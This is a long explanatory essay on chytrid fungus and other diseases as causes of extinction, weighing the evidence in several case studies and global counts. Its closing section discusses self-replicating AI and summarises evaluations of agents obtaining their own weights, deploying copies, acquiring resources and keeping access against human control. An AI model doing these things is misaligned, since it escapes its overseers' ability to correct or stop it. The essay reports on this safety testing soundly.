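The frogs were found at altitudes from 100 to more than 3,500 metres. On average, the new finds were at about the same altitude as the historical ones, so a retreat to warm lowlands does not explain how these species survived.

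Researchers quoted in Reptiles Magazine's *32 harlequin frog species thought extinct rediscovered* say that "rediscovery does not mean recovery". Finding a few adults shows that a species is not extinct, but those adults could be its last. To show recovery, biologists need repeated counts that rise over several generations, with young frogs reaching breeding age.

The genetic results are also a reason for caution, because among six species, those that had been missing longest had the least genetic variation for selection to act on. The researchers had older samples for only two of these species. One had clearly lost variation since then and the other had not, so the pattern across species may partly reflect differences that existed before the declines.

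### The populations that left no survivors

Studies of evolved resistance have a survivorship bias, because researchers can test only populations that still exist. If an outbreak reaches 100 lakes and only ten contain enough resistant frogs to persist, a biologist who arrives 20 years later will find ten populations, all of them resistant. The biologist could wrongly conclude that frogs usually evolve enough resistance to survive, because the populations that died out in the other 90 lakes are missing from the sample.

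The same selection can make populations seem to have evolved when they have not. If the frogs in those ten lakes were already resistant, the average resistance of the surviving populations would be higher than the average of all populations before the outbreak, even though no population had changed.

The Yosemite work is open to this bias because its three source populations were among the largest in the park, while most populations of the species die out after Bd arrives. Large populations were a sensible choice for a rescue programme, but they provide little evidence of how often populations recover on their own. To estimate that, biologists have to start with a list compiled before the outbreak and count every population that disappeared as a failure.

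### Heated shelters for Australian frogs

Conservationists have also tried to keep frogs alive without waiting for resistance to evolve. Anthony Waddle and colleagues (2024) used the fact that some frogs tolerate heat better than Bd does. In Sydney, they put green and golden bell frogs into large outdoor tubs containing piles of bricks inside small greenhouses, and shaded half of the greenhouses to keep them cooler.

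*Disease Refuge or Ecological Trap* (Holmes, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports that frogs with unshaded shelters were on average 3.1 °C warmer and had much lighter infections. Frogs that cleared Bd in the warmth also resisted later infection in the cold. They acquired this protection during their lives, so there is no reason to expect their offspring to inherit it.

Holmes and colleagues then measured temperatures in the same kind of shelter at Werribee, a cooler site near Melbourne, and compared them with the Sydney records.

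| Winter measurement | Sydney | Werribee |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one hour above 25 °C | 82.5% | 13.1% |
| Average time above 25 °C per day | 4.2 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Average gain over the day's highest air temperature | 17.5 °C | 6.3 °C |

The Werribee shelters typically peaked at about 21 °C, which is ideal for Bd, while the space under a wooden board nearby peaked at about 9 °C, where the fungus grows slowly. Frogs that chose the warmer place could become sicker. This is a prediction, because the Werribee trial contained no frogs. The extra warmth might also strengthen frogs' immune defences. The two sites were monitored in different years.

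Laboratory heat treatment has had setbacks too. Holmes and colleagues cite a trial, described in *Spontaneous reoccurrence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis infections in Australian green tree frogs*, in which researchers kept 13 green tree frogs at 29 to 34 °C for four weeks. Four of the frogs later tested positive again.

*Chytridiomycosis infection and heat compromise sperm quality in a threatened frog* (Upton, Ibbotson and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible side effect of heat treatment. The researchers gradually warmed captive bell frogs to 37 °C and held them there for six hours. This cleared every infection, but the males' sperm concentration fell and was still low six months later. Only four males provided samples at six months, and the researchers had heated every frog in the colony, so season or captivity could have contributed to the decline. Unlike these frogs, frogs in a shelter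 can move away from the heat.

Changing whole ponds has had mixed results. *Complex Organisms Must Deal with Complex Threats* describes an attempt to protect bell frogs by adjusting the temperature and salinity of their breeding ponds. The frogs still carried heavy infections over the four-year study.

### Removing Bd from ponds in Mallorca

The best-known success at removing Bd from the wild involved the Mallorcan midwife toad. *Successful elimination of a lethal wildlife infectious disease in nature* (Bosch, Sanchez-Tomé and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team first took tadpoles out of their ponds and treated them with an antifungal drug. This cured the tadpoles, but the infection returned after the team put them back. Draining the ponds did not solve the problem either. The team eliminated Bd only after it also disinfected the ponds while the tadpoles were away.

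Science News' *Ponds and their toads cured of dreaded disease* reports that four of the five ponds treated in 2013 were still free of Bd in late 2015. Bosch later wrote that the fungus had not returned, though he cited unpublished results.

Mallorca was an unusually easy place to try this because the midwife toad was the only amphibian in the ponds, and most of the infection was in tadpoles that the team could catch. Mongabay's *Success biologists may have found a way to eliminate amphibian killing fungus* (2015) quotes an objection to using the method elsewhere: "You'd have to sterilize the entire jungle." The disinfectant could also harm other pond life, and the researchers called for studies of its effects before wide use.

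Fernández-Loras, Boyero and Bosch tried to avoid chemicals on the Spanish mainland, where a related toad breeds in cattle troughs. Their paper, *In-situ severe breeding habitat intervention only achieves temporary success*, describes an experiment on 12 troughs in four groups of three. They removed the tadpoles from nine troughs, then dried three of these for at least 20 days and fenced off another three. The remaining three of the 12 were controls, where they put the tadpoles straight back.

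Drying was the only treatment that worked, but its effect was temporary. The dried troughs had no detectable Bd for two years, but in the third year infected tadpoles appeared in two of them. The researchers suspect that the fungus survived on the surrounding land, although an infected adult could also have brought it back.

Even a temporary treatment can help during a first outbreak. Fernández-Loras and colleagues cite trials in which antifungal drugs made infections milder and reduced deaths among young amphibians in the wild. If more animals survive, the population is less likely to disappear before any inherited resistance can spread.

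## Case studies of single extinctions and the standard of proof

MacPhee and Greenwood point out in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (2013) that nobody can satisfy Koch's postulates after an extinction, because no host is left to infect and the pathogen may have died out too. Biologists can infect frogs from a surviving population in a laboratory, but for an extinct species they have only museum specimens, old counts and written records from the time. Nearly all of this evidence is circumstantial, and biologists disagree about how much of it is enough to prove that disease caused an extinction.

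### Six tests for blaming a disease

A convincing case that disease caused an extinction should pass six tests:

1. The species is gone, and not just hard to find.
2. The pathogen was in the animals that died, and not only somewhere in the region.
3. It arrived before the decline began.
4. It kills this species, or at least a close relative.
5. It killed enough animals to account for the loss.
6. Other causes fit the evidence less well.

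A newly arrived pathogen usually leaves visible signs. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, drawing on Preece and colleagues (2017), lists three: the share of infected animals rises quickly, people notice the deaths, and the disease spreads outwards from one place. A pathogen that has been in a population for decades is much harder to detect while it is causing a decline.

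It is also hard to show that a disease killed enough animals. MacPhee and Greenwood think a single outbreak could wipe out a species only under extreme conditions. They consider extinction through repeated outbreaks more likely, which requires a reservoir, infection of the important age groups and a death rate of roughly 50% to 75%.

Judging between causes requires evidence about all of them, as Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) argue in a comment on a worldwide list of amphibian declines attributed to chytridiomycosis. They want assessors to weigh several threats for each species and to distinguish clearly between expert opinion, matching patterns, and counts made before and after a decline.

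### The last snails in the zoo

*Partula turgida* was a tree snail from French Polynesia. An introduced predator, the wolfsnail *Euglandina*, ate all but the last few known snails, which biologists collected for a captive colony. By then they already considered the species and several close relatives extinct in the wild. The colony later died out with an infection of *Steinhausia*, a single-celled parasite belonging to the microsporidia.

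*Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* treats the extinction of *P. turgida* as one of the very few in which infection was unequivocally the immediate cause. MacPhee and Greenwood are less certain. In mussels and other bivalves, *Steinhausia* infects the egg cells and reduces fertility, but it does not seriously threaten any wild population. Nobody had tested healthy *P. turgida*, so the parasite may have been in the colony from the start. A colony that small could also have died out for other reasons.

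Even if the parasite killed all of the last snails, it was only the proximate cause of the extinction. The ultimate cause was the wolfsnail, which had reduced the species to those last individuals.

### The sharp-snouted day frog

The sharp-snouted day frog lived along rainforest streams in northern Queensland and disappeared in the 1990s. Biologists who reviewed the evidence in 2006 proposed that it was the first free-ranging species known to have died out from infection, with disease as both the proximate and the ultimate cause. They argued that the chytrid fungus Bd had caused its population to collapse suddenly. The IUCN now lists the frog as extinct.

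There is good evidence that Bd caused the day frog's extinction. The frogs vanished from protected forest, so habitat loss is a poor explanation. The apparently healthy frogs that biologists took into captivity in 1993 all died, and Bd kills other Queensland frogs in infection trials. The day frog is better documented than the golden toad, which left no bodies to examine. MacPhee and Greenwood also suggest a useful rule, that a cause that has struck many species is more plausible than one invoked only once. Bd easily meets this standard, because researchers watched it eliminate frogs at El Copé and in the Sierra Nevada.

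The evidence on timing is weaker. Bd was unknown to science in 1993, so nobody tested for it in these streams before the frogs began to die, or measured what share of the wild frogs caught it. The Eungella day frog, a species in the same genus, also complicates the case for Bd as the cause, because its remnant populations now live with the fungus. But those frogs descend from the few that survived an earlier collapse, so their survival is little evidence of how a population not previously exposed to Bd would have fared.

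Disease was very probably the main cause. The case counts as the "first" only if strong circumstantial evidence is accepted as documentation, and the 2006 review was right to present the claim as a proposal.

### Two rats on Christmas Island

Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, covers 135 square kilometres and had no permanent human settlement until the late nineteenth century. It had two native rats, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat. Black rats are thought to have come ashore from the ship *Hindustan* in 1899. Soon afterwards people saw sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths, and by 1908 both native species were apparently gone.

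The parasitologist H. E. Durham, who visited during the decline, suspected trypanosomes, single-celled parasites of the blood. Fleas on the black rats could have carried them to the native ones. A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested his idea by extracting DNA from 21 museum skins, cutting a small piece from each where blood vessels were visible. They then looked for a trypanosome gene, using a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to read. A second laboratory, in Copenhagen, repeated part of the work to guard against contamination.

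| Specimens | Date collected | Tested | With trypanosome DNA | Confirmed by both laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rats, including supposed hybrids | 1900–1902 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Maclear's rats | 1900–1903 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Bulldog rats | 1888–1897 | 3 | 0 | – |

Five of the six positive specimens matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of rats. Durham had recorded the one confirmed Maclear's rat as infected.

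All the early specimens are bulldog rats and all the later native ones are Maclear's rats, so nobody has compared the same species at both times. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* nevertheless describes this as a before-and-after comparison for both species. There is no direct evidence that a bulldog rat ever carried the parasite. Three negative results are also very few. If a third of the early rats had been infected, as in the later Maclear's rats, all three specimens would still test negative about 30% of the time.

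The larger problem is showing that *T. lewisi* could have killed the native rats. Most black rats survive it, although it can kill pregnant females or end their pregnancies. Long isolation may have made the island's rats far more vulnerable, but they are extinct, so this cannot be tested by infecting them.

Wyatt and colleagues ruled out one rival explanation, that the native rats disappeared by interbreeding with black rats. Some odd-looking specimens had suggested this, but they were genetically ordinary black rats. The researchers also argue against predation or competition as the cause, because black rats coexist with Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands and the Christmas Island shrew was still alive in 1985. Neither comparison is very strong, since Pacific rats have spread across many islands and may compete better than a species confined to one, and a shrew eats different food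 from a rat.

A different disease is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The researchers looked only for trypanosomes, and any other infection that came ashore with the black rats would have produced the same timing and perhaps the same sick animals on the paths. Disease is a good explanation for such a rapid collapse, but the evidence that this particular parasite was the cause is only moderate.

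### The Kihansi spray toad: a dam and a fungus

The Kihansi spray toad, discovered in 1996, lived only in the spray of waterfalls in one Tanzanian gorge. A hydroelectric dam then cut the river's flow by about 90%. The wetlands dried out, and the population fell below 2,000 by March 2001. Conservationists sent several hundred toads to American zoos and installed sprinklers to replace the spray. The wild population rose to almost 18,000 by June 2003 but nearly disappeared within months, and the species was declared extinct in the wild in 2009.

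Many people also blamed this second crash on the dam, or on an accidental release of contaminated sediment from it. But toads that died during the crash had Bd over more than half of their skin, enough to kill them. Sewell and colleagues also cite tests that found no Bd in 99 toads collected in the gorge between 1996 and 2002, or in about 400 sent abroad for breeding. If just 3% of the toads had carried the fungus, 99 accurate tests would have had only about a 5% chance of missing it. This is much stronger evidence that the pathogen was new than the three bulldog rats provided.

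Sewell and colleagues then identified the lineage of the fungus. They took a foot from each of four toads that had been found dead between June and August 2003 and kept in alcohol, then sequenced all the DNA in the two samples with the most Bd. Only about one fragment in 10,000 came from the fungus's mitochondria, but these fragments covered 92% of the mitochondrial genome in one toad and 82% in the other. Both infections were from the African lineage BdCAPE, not the worldwide lineage BdGPL.

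The two genomes differed at 46 places. At the mutation rate the team used, two strains would need six or seven years to diverge that much. Either more than one strain infected the toads, or some of the differences are errors in reading old, degraded DNA. The genomes show which fungus was present, but the earlier, uninfected specimens are better evidence of when it arrived.

The dam could still have made the outbreak worse. Surveys in the surrounding mountains found Bd in other amphibians, including a close relative of the spray toad, but the infected animals looked healthy. Sewell and colleagues suggest that the altered habitat may have amplified the disease in the gorge. That is possible, but the spray toad may simply be more susceptible than the other species, as susceptibility to Bd often varies among amphibians.

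Biologists can still experiment on only one of these species, the spray toad. They could give captive toads the same dose of BdCAPE under heavy and light spray and compare the deaths. Without such a trial, the evidence best supports Bd as the main cause of the final crash and the dam as a possible contributing cause. The toads had recovered from the worst of the drying before the fungus killed them, though only with the help of sprinklers.

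### A thousand toads released in 2022

Mtui, Haule and colleagues (2026) report in *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* that conservationists returned 1,000 captive-bred toads to the gorge in February 2022, in ten mesh cages of 100 toads each. Nine cages received extra insects on a schedule that tapered off over six months. The tenth received only insects trapped in the wetland, and only for the first two weeks. With or without the extra food, 93% of the toads were dead after four months and 98% after six. Starvation was therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although a single cage is a weak control.

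A laboratory in San Diego later tested 15 of the carcasses in three pools of five and found BdCAPE in every pool. A toad found dead in a cage that December also carried it. A pool tests positive if even one toad in it is infected, and carcasses from the same jar can contaminate each other. A less sensitive test in Tanzania found nothing in 15 other carcasses.

The strength of the positive results is more informative. The test copies Bd's DNA in rounds that each roughly double the amount, so a heavy infection shows up after fewer rounds. The toad samples tested positive after 22 to 26 rounds, while samples from infected frogs of other species in the gorge took 28 to 38. Ten rounds represent about a thousandfold difference in DNA, so at least some of the dead toads were probably heavily infected, even allowing for the pooling.

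Mtui and colleagues write in their summary that the tests "confirmed" BdCAPE as the cause of the deaths, but in their discussion that it "likely caused" them. The second wording is right, because the study had no cages at a site free of Bd and nobody reported examining the skin for fatal damage. Crowding in the cages may also have worsened the disease, since it helps Bd build up. Each cage held 100 toads on little more than half a square metre, roughly 40 times the density of the wild population in 2003.

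Of 31 young born in the cages, two survived to maturity and bred. The researchers found Bd in 32% of their samples from the gorge and conclude that it still blocks the toad's return. They recommend further experimental releases and perhaps immunisation, hoping that toads able to live with the fungus will emerge.

### The four cases compared

| Test | *Partula turgida* | Sharp-snouted day frog | Christmas Island rats | Kihansi spray toad |
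|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species gone | Met | Met | Met | Met in the wild; survives in captivity |
| Pathogen in the dying animals | Met | Met | Met for Maclear's rat; untestable for the bulldog rat without later specimens | Met |
| Arrived before the decline | Unmet in the wild; untestable in the colony | Unmet; timing only inferred | Untestable for Maclear's rat without earlier specimens | Met |
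| Kills this host or a relative | Untestable | Met, mainly from captive deaths and other frogs | Untestable; black rats usually survive | Met |
| Enough deaths | Met in the colony; unmet in the wild | Untestable; nobody measured infection in the wild | Untestable | Probably met |
| Rival causes fit worse | Unmet | Met | Unmet; another disease remains possible | Met for the final crash; the dam may have contributed |

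The snail is often called the only proven extinction by infection, but disease explains less of its loss than that of any other species in the table. Biologists could be sure that infection killed the last few snails because they died in a zoo, where someone could examine them. By the time a species is reduced to a few captive animals, something other than disease has nearly always caused most of its decline.

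### How strict proof undercounts and matching patterns overcount

McCallum found that few past extinctions are certainly due to disease, partly because evidence of disease does not always survive in museum specimens. The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was heavily hunted, but captive animals also suffered outbreaks resembling distemper around the time the species became rare. Distemper viruses store their genes as RNA, which decays much faster than DNA, so MacPhee and Greenwood doubt that skins or bones could ever show whether distemper was involved. Any count limited to directly proven cases therefore excludes the thylacine, whether or not disease contributed to its extinction.

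Strict tests also miss extinctions that disease causes indirectly. A wasting disease destroyed eelgrass on both sides of the Atlantic, and the eelgrass limpet, which depended on it, died out. Examining preserved limpets would not reveal the pathogen, because it infected the plant.

Accepting a matching pattern as proof can lead to the opposite error. Poynton's toad, another species from the Udzungwa Mountains, has not been seen since its discovery in 2003, the year Bd struck the spray toad nearby. Nobody knows whether it was ever infected, or even whether it is extinct, but a lenient assessor might count it as a victim of Bd because the place, date and kind of animal all fit. Bd is now so widespread that a frog declining for almost any reason may have the fungus somewhere in its range.

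Experts can add to this error unintentionally. Lambert and colleagues warn that specialists have a stake in their subject being taken seriously, and know more about the threat they study than about other threats. Later papers then repeat the claim without the doubts. Wyatt and colleagues wrote in their title that the rats' extinction "correlates with" an introduced disease. *Euglenozoa*, a review of the wider group to which trypanosomes belong, states that *T. lewisi* drove Maclear's rat to extinction. *Leishmania major and Trypanosoma lewisi infection in invasive and native rodents* states that the parasite caused the extinction of both native species, although nobody has found it in a bulldog rat.

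Suppose that disease was the main cause of 30 out of 100 extinctions. If direct proof survives for one in ten of those 30, assessors who require it would count three. Assessors who accept any sudden decline in a region with a suitable pathogen might count 27 of the 30, but also 21 of the 70 that had other causes, for a total of 48. Both totals would be far from the true number, and nearly half of the species in the larger one would be included by mistake.

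## Global counts of extinctions caused by disease

For *Evidence for the role of infectious disease in species extinction and endangerment* (2006), Smith, Sax and Lafferty looked up the causes given for 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500. Infectious disease contributed to 31 of them, or just under 4%. It also contributed to the status of fewer than 8% of the 2,852 species then classed as Critically Endangered. By this count, disease is a minor cause of extinction. In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), however, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues linked 90 confirmed or presumed extinctions to a single disease, chytridiomycosis.

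Much of the gap comes from how assessors classified frogs that nobody could find. The 2006 count used the 2004 Red List, which listed many of these frogs as Critically Endangered instead of Extinct. At the time, biologists also could not explain nearly half of the rapid declines in amphibians. This affects the total because disease threatens amphibians far more than other groups. MacPhee and Greenwood note that amphibians made up 30% of the critically endangered animals in the 2006 survey, but about 75% of those threatened by disease.

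The figure of 31 has also changed meaning in later work. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* describes the 31 as extinctions that "could be attributed to infectious disease", which readers could easily take to mean that disease was the main cause.

### What a Red List entry records

Red List assessors give each species a category of extinction risk and choose the threats to it from a standard classification. They can list several threats, including ones they expect only in the future. On the 2015 Red List, extinct plants and vertebrates had an average of 1.9 listed threats each. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) explains that assessors mark data as observed, estimated, inferred or suspected where they can. The evidence for a listed threat may therefore range from a pathologist's examination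 of dead animals to an informed guess.

Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011), in *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, searched the full entries of 421 threatened or extinct amphibian species with chytridiomycosis or Bd listed as a threat for direct evidence of the disease. Researchers had found the fungus and confirmed that it caused disease in only 63 species, or 15%. The other 358 included species in which nobody had detected Bd and species that carried it without symptoms.

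Outdated entries explained only part of the missing evidence. Heard and colleagues searched the scientific literature for 123 critically endangered species whose entries dated from 2004 and contained no such evidence. Among 751 results, they found confirmed infections in ten of the species, five of which had developed the disease. Evidence was scarce even for the amphibians in the steepest decline. Chytridiomycosis was a listed threat for 28 of the 36 species whose status had worsened by three or more Red List categories between 1980 and 2004, but only 39% of those 28 had evidence for it.

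Assessors list unconfirmed threats as a precaution, because overlooking a real one could lead to a species' extinction. This is sensible for conservation, but it makes the listings a poor basis for counting how many extinctions disease has caused. Missing evidence of disease does not show that the disease was harmless, because researchers cannot swab frogs that have already disappeared.

Assessors list disease as a threat more often for amphibians and birds that are closer to extinction, and they seldom list it as the only one. Disease may be pushing these species towards extinction, but biologists also examine rare species more closely, so they are more likely to notice an infection.

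### The count of 501 declining amphibians

Scheele and colleagues combined the Red List with published papers and the knowledge of amphibian specialists from many countries. They attributed a decline to chytridiomycosis if someone had diagnosed it as the cause of deaths in the wild or, without a diagnosis, if the decline fitted the disease's usual pattern. They had to rely on this pattern for most species, because declines peaked in the 1980s, one to two decades before biologists discovered Bd.

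Researchers concluded that chytrid fungus had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, or 6.5% of those described. They sorted these species into five classes: declined by less than 20%, declined by 20–90%, declined by more than 90%, presumed extinct, and extinct.

| Outcome | Species | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild | 90 | 18% |
| Declined by more than 90% | 124 | 25% |
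| Declined by less than that | 287 | 57% |

The total of 501 therefore includes some species that have lost less than a fifth of their numbers. This weakens Scheele and colleagues' comparison with cats and rodents, because the figures for those animals, 430 and 420, count only threatened species. Their comparison with other wildlife diseases is more convincing because the gap is so large. They cite six bat species affected by white-nose syndrome and 23 bird species affected by West Nile virus.

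The researchers attribute every decline on the list to Bd, except that of the fire salamander, which they attribute to Bsal. Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean have 228 of the species, South America has 200, and Australia and New Zealand have 44. Africa, North America and Europe together have 29. The researchers knew of no declines in Asia, but they acknowledge that biologists know less about amphibian populations there.

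Three groups of frogs and toads from Central and South America (*Atelopus*, *Craugastor* and *Telmatobius*) make up about 96 of the 214 species (45%) that went extinct or declined by more than 90%. If experts misjudged the cause of decline in one of these groups, the total could be wrong by dozens of species.

### How many species are recovering

Of the 411 species on the list that survive, Scheele and colleagues knew the population trend for 292. They saw early signs of recovery in 60 of these, or about 20%. They report that 197 were still declining, which would leave about 35 that had stopped declining but not begun to recover.

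The 60 species in recovery make up 20% of the species with known trends but 12% of all 501, because the larger total includes extinct species and survivors that nobody monitors. "Recovery" here usually meant a small increase in one population, not a return to former numbers across the species' range. The researchers estimated that a species that had declined by more than 90% but was otherwise average had less than a one in ten chance of recovery.

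Luedtke and colleagues found that 120 amphibian species have moved to a safer Red List category since 1980. Conservation work led to 63 of these improvements, nearly all through habitat protection. The other 57 species improved without help, and most of those had survived a rapid decline linked to chytridiomycosis.

### The dispute over the evidence

Scheele and colleagues gave each of the 501 species a score from 1 to 4 for the strength of the evidence against the disease.

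| Score | Evidence | Species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert opinion only | 58 (11.6%) |
| 2 or 3 | One or more matching patterns, such as declines in other species at the same place | 420 (83.8%) |
| 4 | Good sampling before and after the decline | 23 (4.6%) |

So even by the researchers' own scoring, fewer than one species in twenty had the kind of record that biologists collected at El Copé.

In 2020, Lambert and colleagues tried to reproduce the scores and could not. In the published data table, 451 cells (22%) in the four columns for common kinds of evidence were blank or unclear. When Lambert's team recalculated the scores from those columns, more than half changed. Many species fell from 3 to 1, meaning the only evidence left was expert opinion.

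The critics also read the references for the 23 species with the highest score and could clearly confirm that score for at most five. For 21 species with a score of 2 or 3, the only reference was a survey of expert opinion, which did not contain the kind of evidence those scores require.

In their *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that the four columns had never contained all their evidence. They had used 454 references and, in some cases, the judgement of specialists who knew the animals and places. Groups of experts had answered structured questions and checked one another's assessments. The original data file also contained eight worked examples, which they said the critics had overlooked.

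The reply's best argument is that the critics' method led them to doubt the role of Bsal in the collapse of fire salamanders in northern Europe, although this cause is well known and both infection trials and field counts support it. A method that leads to this doubt is too mechanical. Scheele and colleagues also defend their use of old papers that attributed declines to other causes. A 1989 paper reported that Australia's corroboree frogs had declined during a drought, but later research showed that chytridiomycosis was involved. The old counts are still useful even if the original explanation was incomplete.

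The reply is less convincing on whether others can check the results. If important evidence lies outside the table, readers need to know what it was for each species, but eight worked examples cover fewer than 2% of the list. Scheele and colleagues also claim "unambiguous evidence" that the disease affected at least 501 species, although they had classed 58 of these as resting on expert opinion alone.

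The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Lambert and colleagues accept that chytridiomycosis has "irrefutably harmed amphibians", that the evidence already justifies action, and that expert opinion is essential in conservation. They include Martha Crump, who counted the last golden toads, and Vance Vredenburg, who recorded the frog die-offs in the Sierra Nevada. Scheele and colleagues acknowledge that the columns did not capture everything and that they sometimes added expert judgement to the published evidence.

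The critics showed that outsiders cannot verify many of the attributions, but they did not show that the attributions are wrong. They did not propose a lower total or give a separate result for the 90 extinctions. The figure of 501 is best read as the informed judgement of specialists. It may well be about right, but no one can tell from the published data how far off it might be.

### The second Global Amphibian Assessment

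IUCN published its first Global Amphibian Assessment in 2004. Of the species whose status had worsened since 1980, it classed 48% as "enigmatic", meaning that they had declined for no known reason. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* was already a suspected cause.

*Mapping the Global Emergence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis, the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus* describes a test of this suspicion that did not require judging each species separately. The researchers compared 3,961 sites, some where surveys had detected the fungus and some where they had not. On average, more species had declined enigmatically at the sites where it was detected. This is only weak evidence of a link, because biologists may have looked hardest for the fungus where frogs had already vanished.

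The second assessment, which IUCN completed in June 2022, covers 8,011 species and draws on more than 1,000 experts. Luedtke and colleagues report that the assessors used current knowledge to estimate the category each species should have had in 1980 and in 2004. Without this step, a better map of a frog's range could be mistaken for a change in its status. For each species whose status had really worsened, the assessors then chose the threat that had contributed most. Luedtke and colleagues therefore count main causes, whereas Smith and colleagues count contributing causes.

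| Main driver | 1980–2004 (482 species worsened) | 2004–2022 (306 species worsened) |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 281 (58%) | 69 (23%) |
| Habitat loss | 156 (32%) | 112 (37%) |
| Climate change | 6 (1%) | 119 (39%) |

Many of the species most susceptible to Bd had already collapsed by 2004, so fewer were left to decline, and the fall in the share for disease does not mean that the fungus has become milder. Many of the changes attributed to climate rest on projections, and such changes more often moved species into the less severe categories. Among species that became "Possibly Extinct", disease was the main driver for 79% in the first period and 89% in the second. New clusters of disease-related decline have also appeared in central and eastern Africa.

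The assessment lists 37 amphibians as extinct and 185 as possibly extinct, so as many as 222 may have disappeared over the past 150 years. Only four of the 37 were confirmed extinct after 2004. Two of these, the sharp-snouted day frog and the harlequin toad *Atelopus chiriquiensis*, had suffered collapses linked to chytridiomycosis in the 1990s. Assessors blame the spread of farming for the other two.

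This assessment is not an independent check on the 2019 study. Scheele and colleagues used the Red List as one of their sources, and at least seven scientists co-authored both papers. If specialists share a mistaken belief about why a group of frogs vanished, the error will appear in both sets of figures.

### "More than 70" extinctions

The 2024 review *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, by McCallum and two colleagues, states that Bd has caused more than 70 vertebrate extinctions. It cites the 2019 study for this figure, which that study gives as 90. The review contains no calculation to account for the difference.

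The reviewers may have written "more than 70" out of caution, since it is also true of 90. They may also have left out species that survive in captivity, since the 90 are species thought to be extinct in the wild. Rediscoveries could also explain the lower figure. By the lower estimate, biologists have found a quarter of the missing harlequin frogs again, and if the same share of the 90 had turned up alive, about 68 would remain. But Scheele and colleagues should already have excluded any species found before their study.

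The same sentence in the review attributes about 500 "endangerments" to Bd, although the study counted declines, some of them small. This suggests that the review is a loose summary of the study. Its extinction figure is not a new count and is not a good reason to revise the 90.

### How the definition changes the total

The percentages published in the second assessment can be used to estimate how many possible extinctions were caused mainly by disease. The number of possibly extinct amphibian species rose from 24 in 1980 to 162 in 2004, an increase of 138. If disease was the main driver for 79% of these, that is about 109 species. The number rose by another 23 by 2022, and 89% of 23 is about 20. The total is roughly 130 species, which is approximate because it treats the net increases as the number of species that entered the category.

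| What is counted | Amphibian species |
|---|---|
| Confirmed extinct between 2004 and 2022, decline linked to chytridiomycosis | 2 |
| Confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, disease at least a contributing cause | 90 |
| Possibly extinct since 1980, disease the main cause | about 130 |
| Extinct with disease as the sole cause | no published total |

The third figure should not be larger than the second, because disease was a contributing cause for every species for which it was the main cause. The two assessments must therefore have used different standards, perhaps for when to count a missing frog as lost or for which declines to blame on disease. The difference of about 40 species gives some idea of how much such judgements affect the count, even among specialists who largely share the same information.

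Including possible extinctions also changes disease's share of all extinctions. If the 162 amphibians that were possibly extinct in 2004 are added to the 833 extinctions that Smith and colleagues examined, and 109 of the 162 are attributed to disease, its share rises from just under 4% to about 14%. The 14% figure is probably too high, because a fair comparison would also add possibly extinct plants, birds and other animals, most of which disappeared for other reasons.

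A count of extinctions caused by disease alone would be much smaller, and may not be possible. Scheele and colleagues describe chytridiomycosis as the main driver for many species and one of several threats for others, but do not say how many species are in each group. No extinct amphibian on the 2015 Red List had invasive species, a category that normally includes introduced diseases, as its only listed cause. This is partly because assessors tend to list every plausible threat, so it does not show that disease never caused an extinction by itself.

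All these totals leave out species that disappeared before anyone named them, as some did at El Copé, and functional extinctions such as the American chestnut's.

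## What untargeted disease implies for self-replicating AI

Whichever total is right, some species have disappeared because of an organism with no aims at all. This fact can serve as the first step in an argument about AI:

1. Something that copies itself and spreads can destroy a thing it does not aim at.
2. AI agents may come to copy themselves beyond anyone's control.
3. AI agents could therefore do people serious harm without being hostile to them.

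The disease record supports the first premise well. It provides no evidence for the second, which depends on what AI agents can do and how well people secure their computers. The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that uncontrolled copying would damage something people cannot do without. The chytrid fungus harms frogs by growing in their skin, but software runs on computers, so it would have to harm people indirectly.

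Even with that premise, the argument shows only that harm is possible without hostility. Disease contributed to under 4% of documented extinctions in the 2006 count, so the record gives no reason to expect catastrophe whenever something new begins to spread.

Ordinary software provides a closer example of untargeted harm. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It kept reinstalling itself on the same machines until thousands slowed down or stopped, which he apparently had not intended. Administrators brought it under control within days. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the AI version of this threat less novel than it seems.

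### What tests of AI copying have found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs both the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software to run them, so a copied file alone does not qualify.

*RepliBench*, a set of tests published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in April 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain its own weights, install them on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access without people regaining control. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because a model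 that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if the attempts are independent.

All the models failed the test that imitated a financial company's identity check, and they struggled to set up copies that kept running. A model that fails some of the tests probably cannot replicate in the wild. The Institute tested each ability separately, so even a model that passes them all might be unable to put the steps together.

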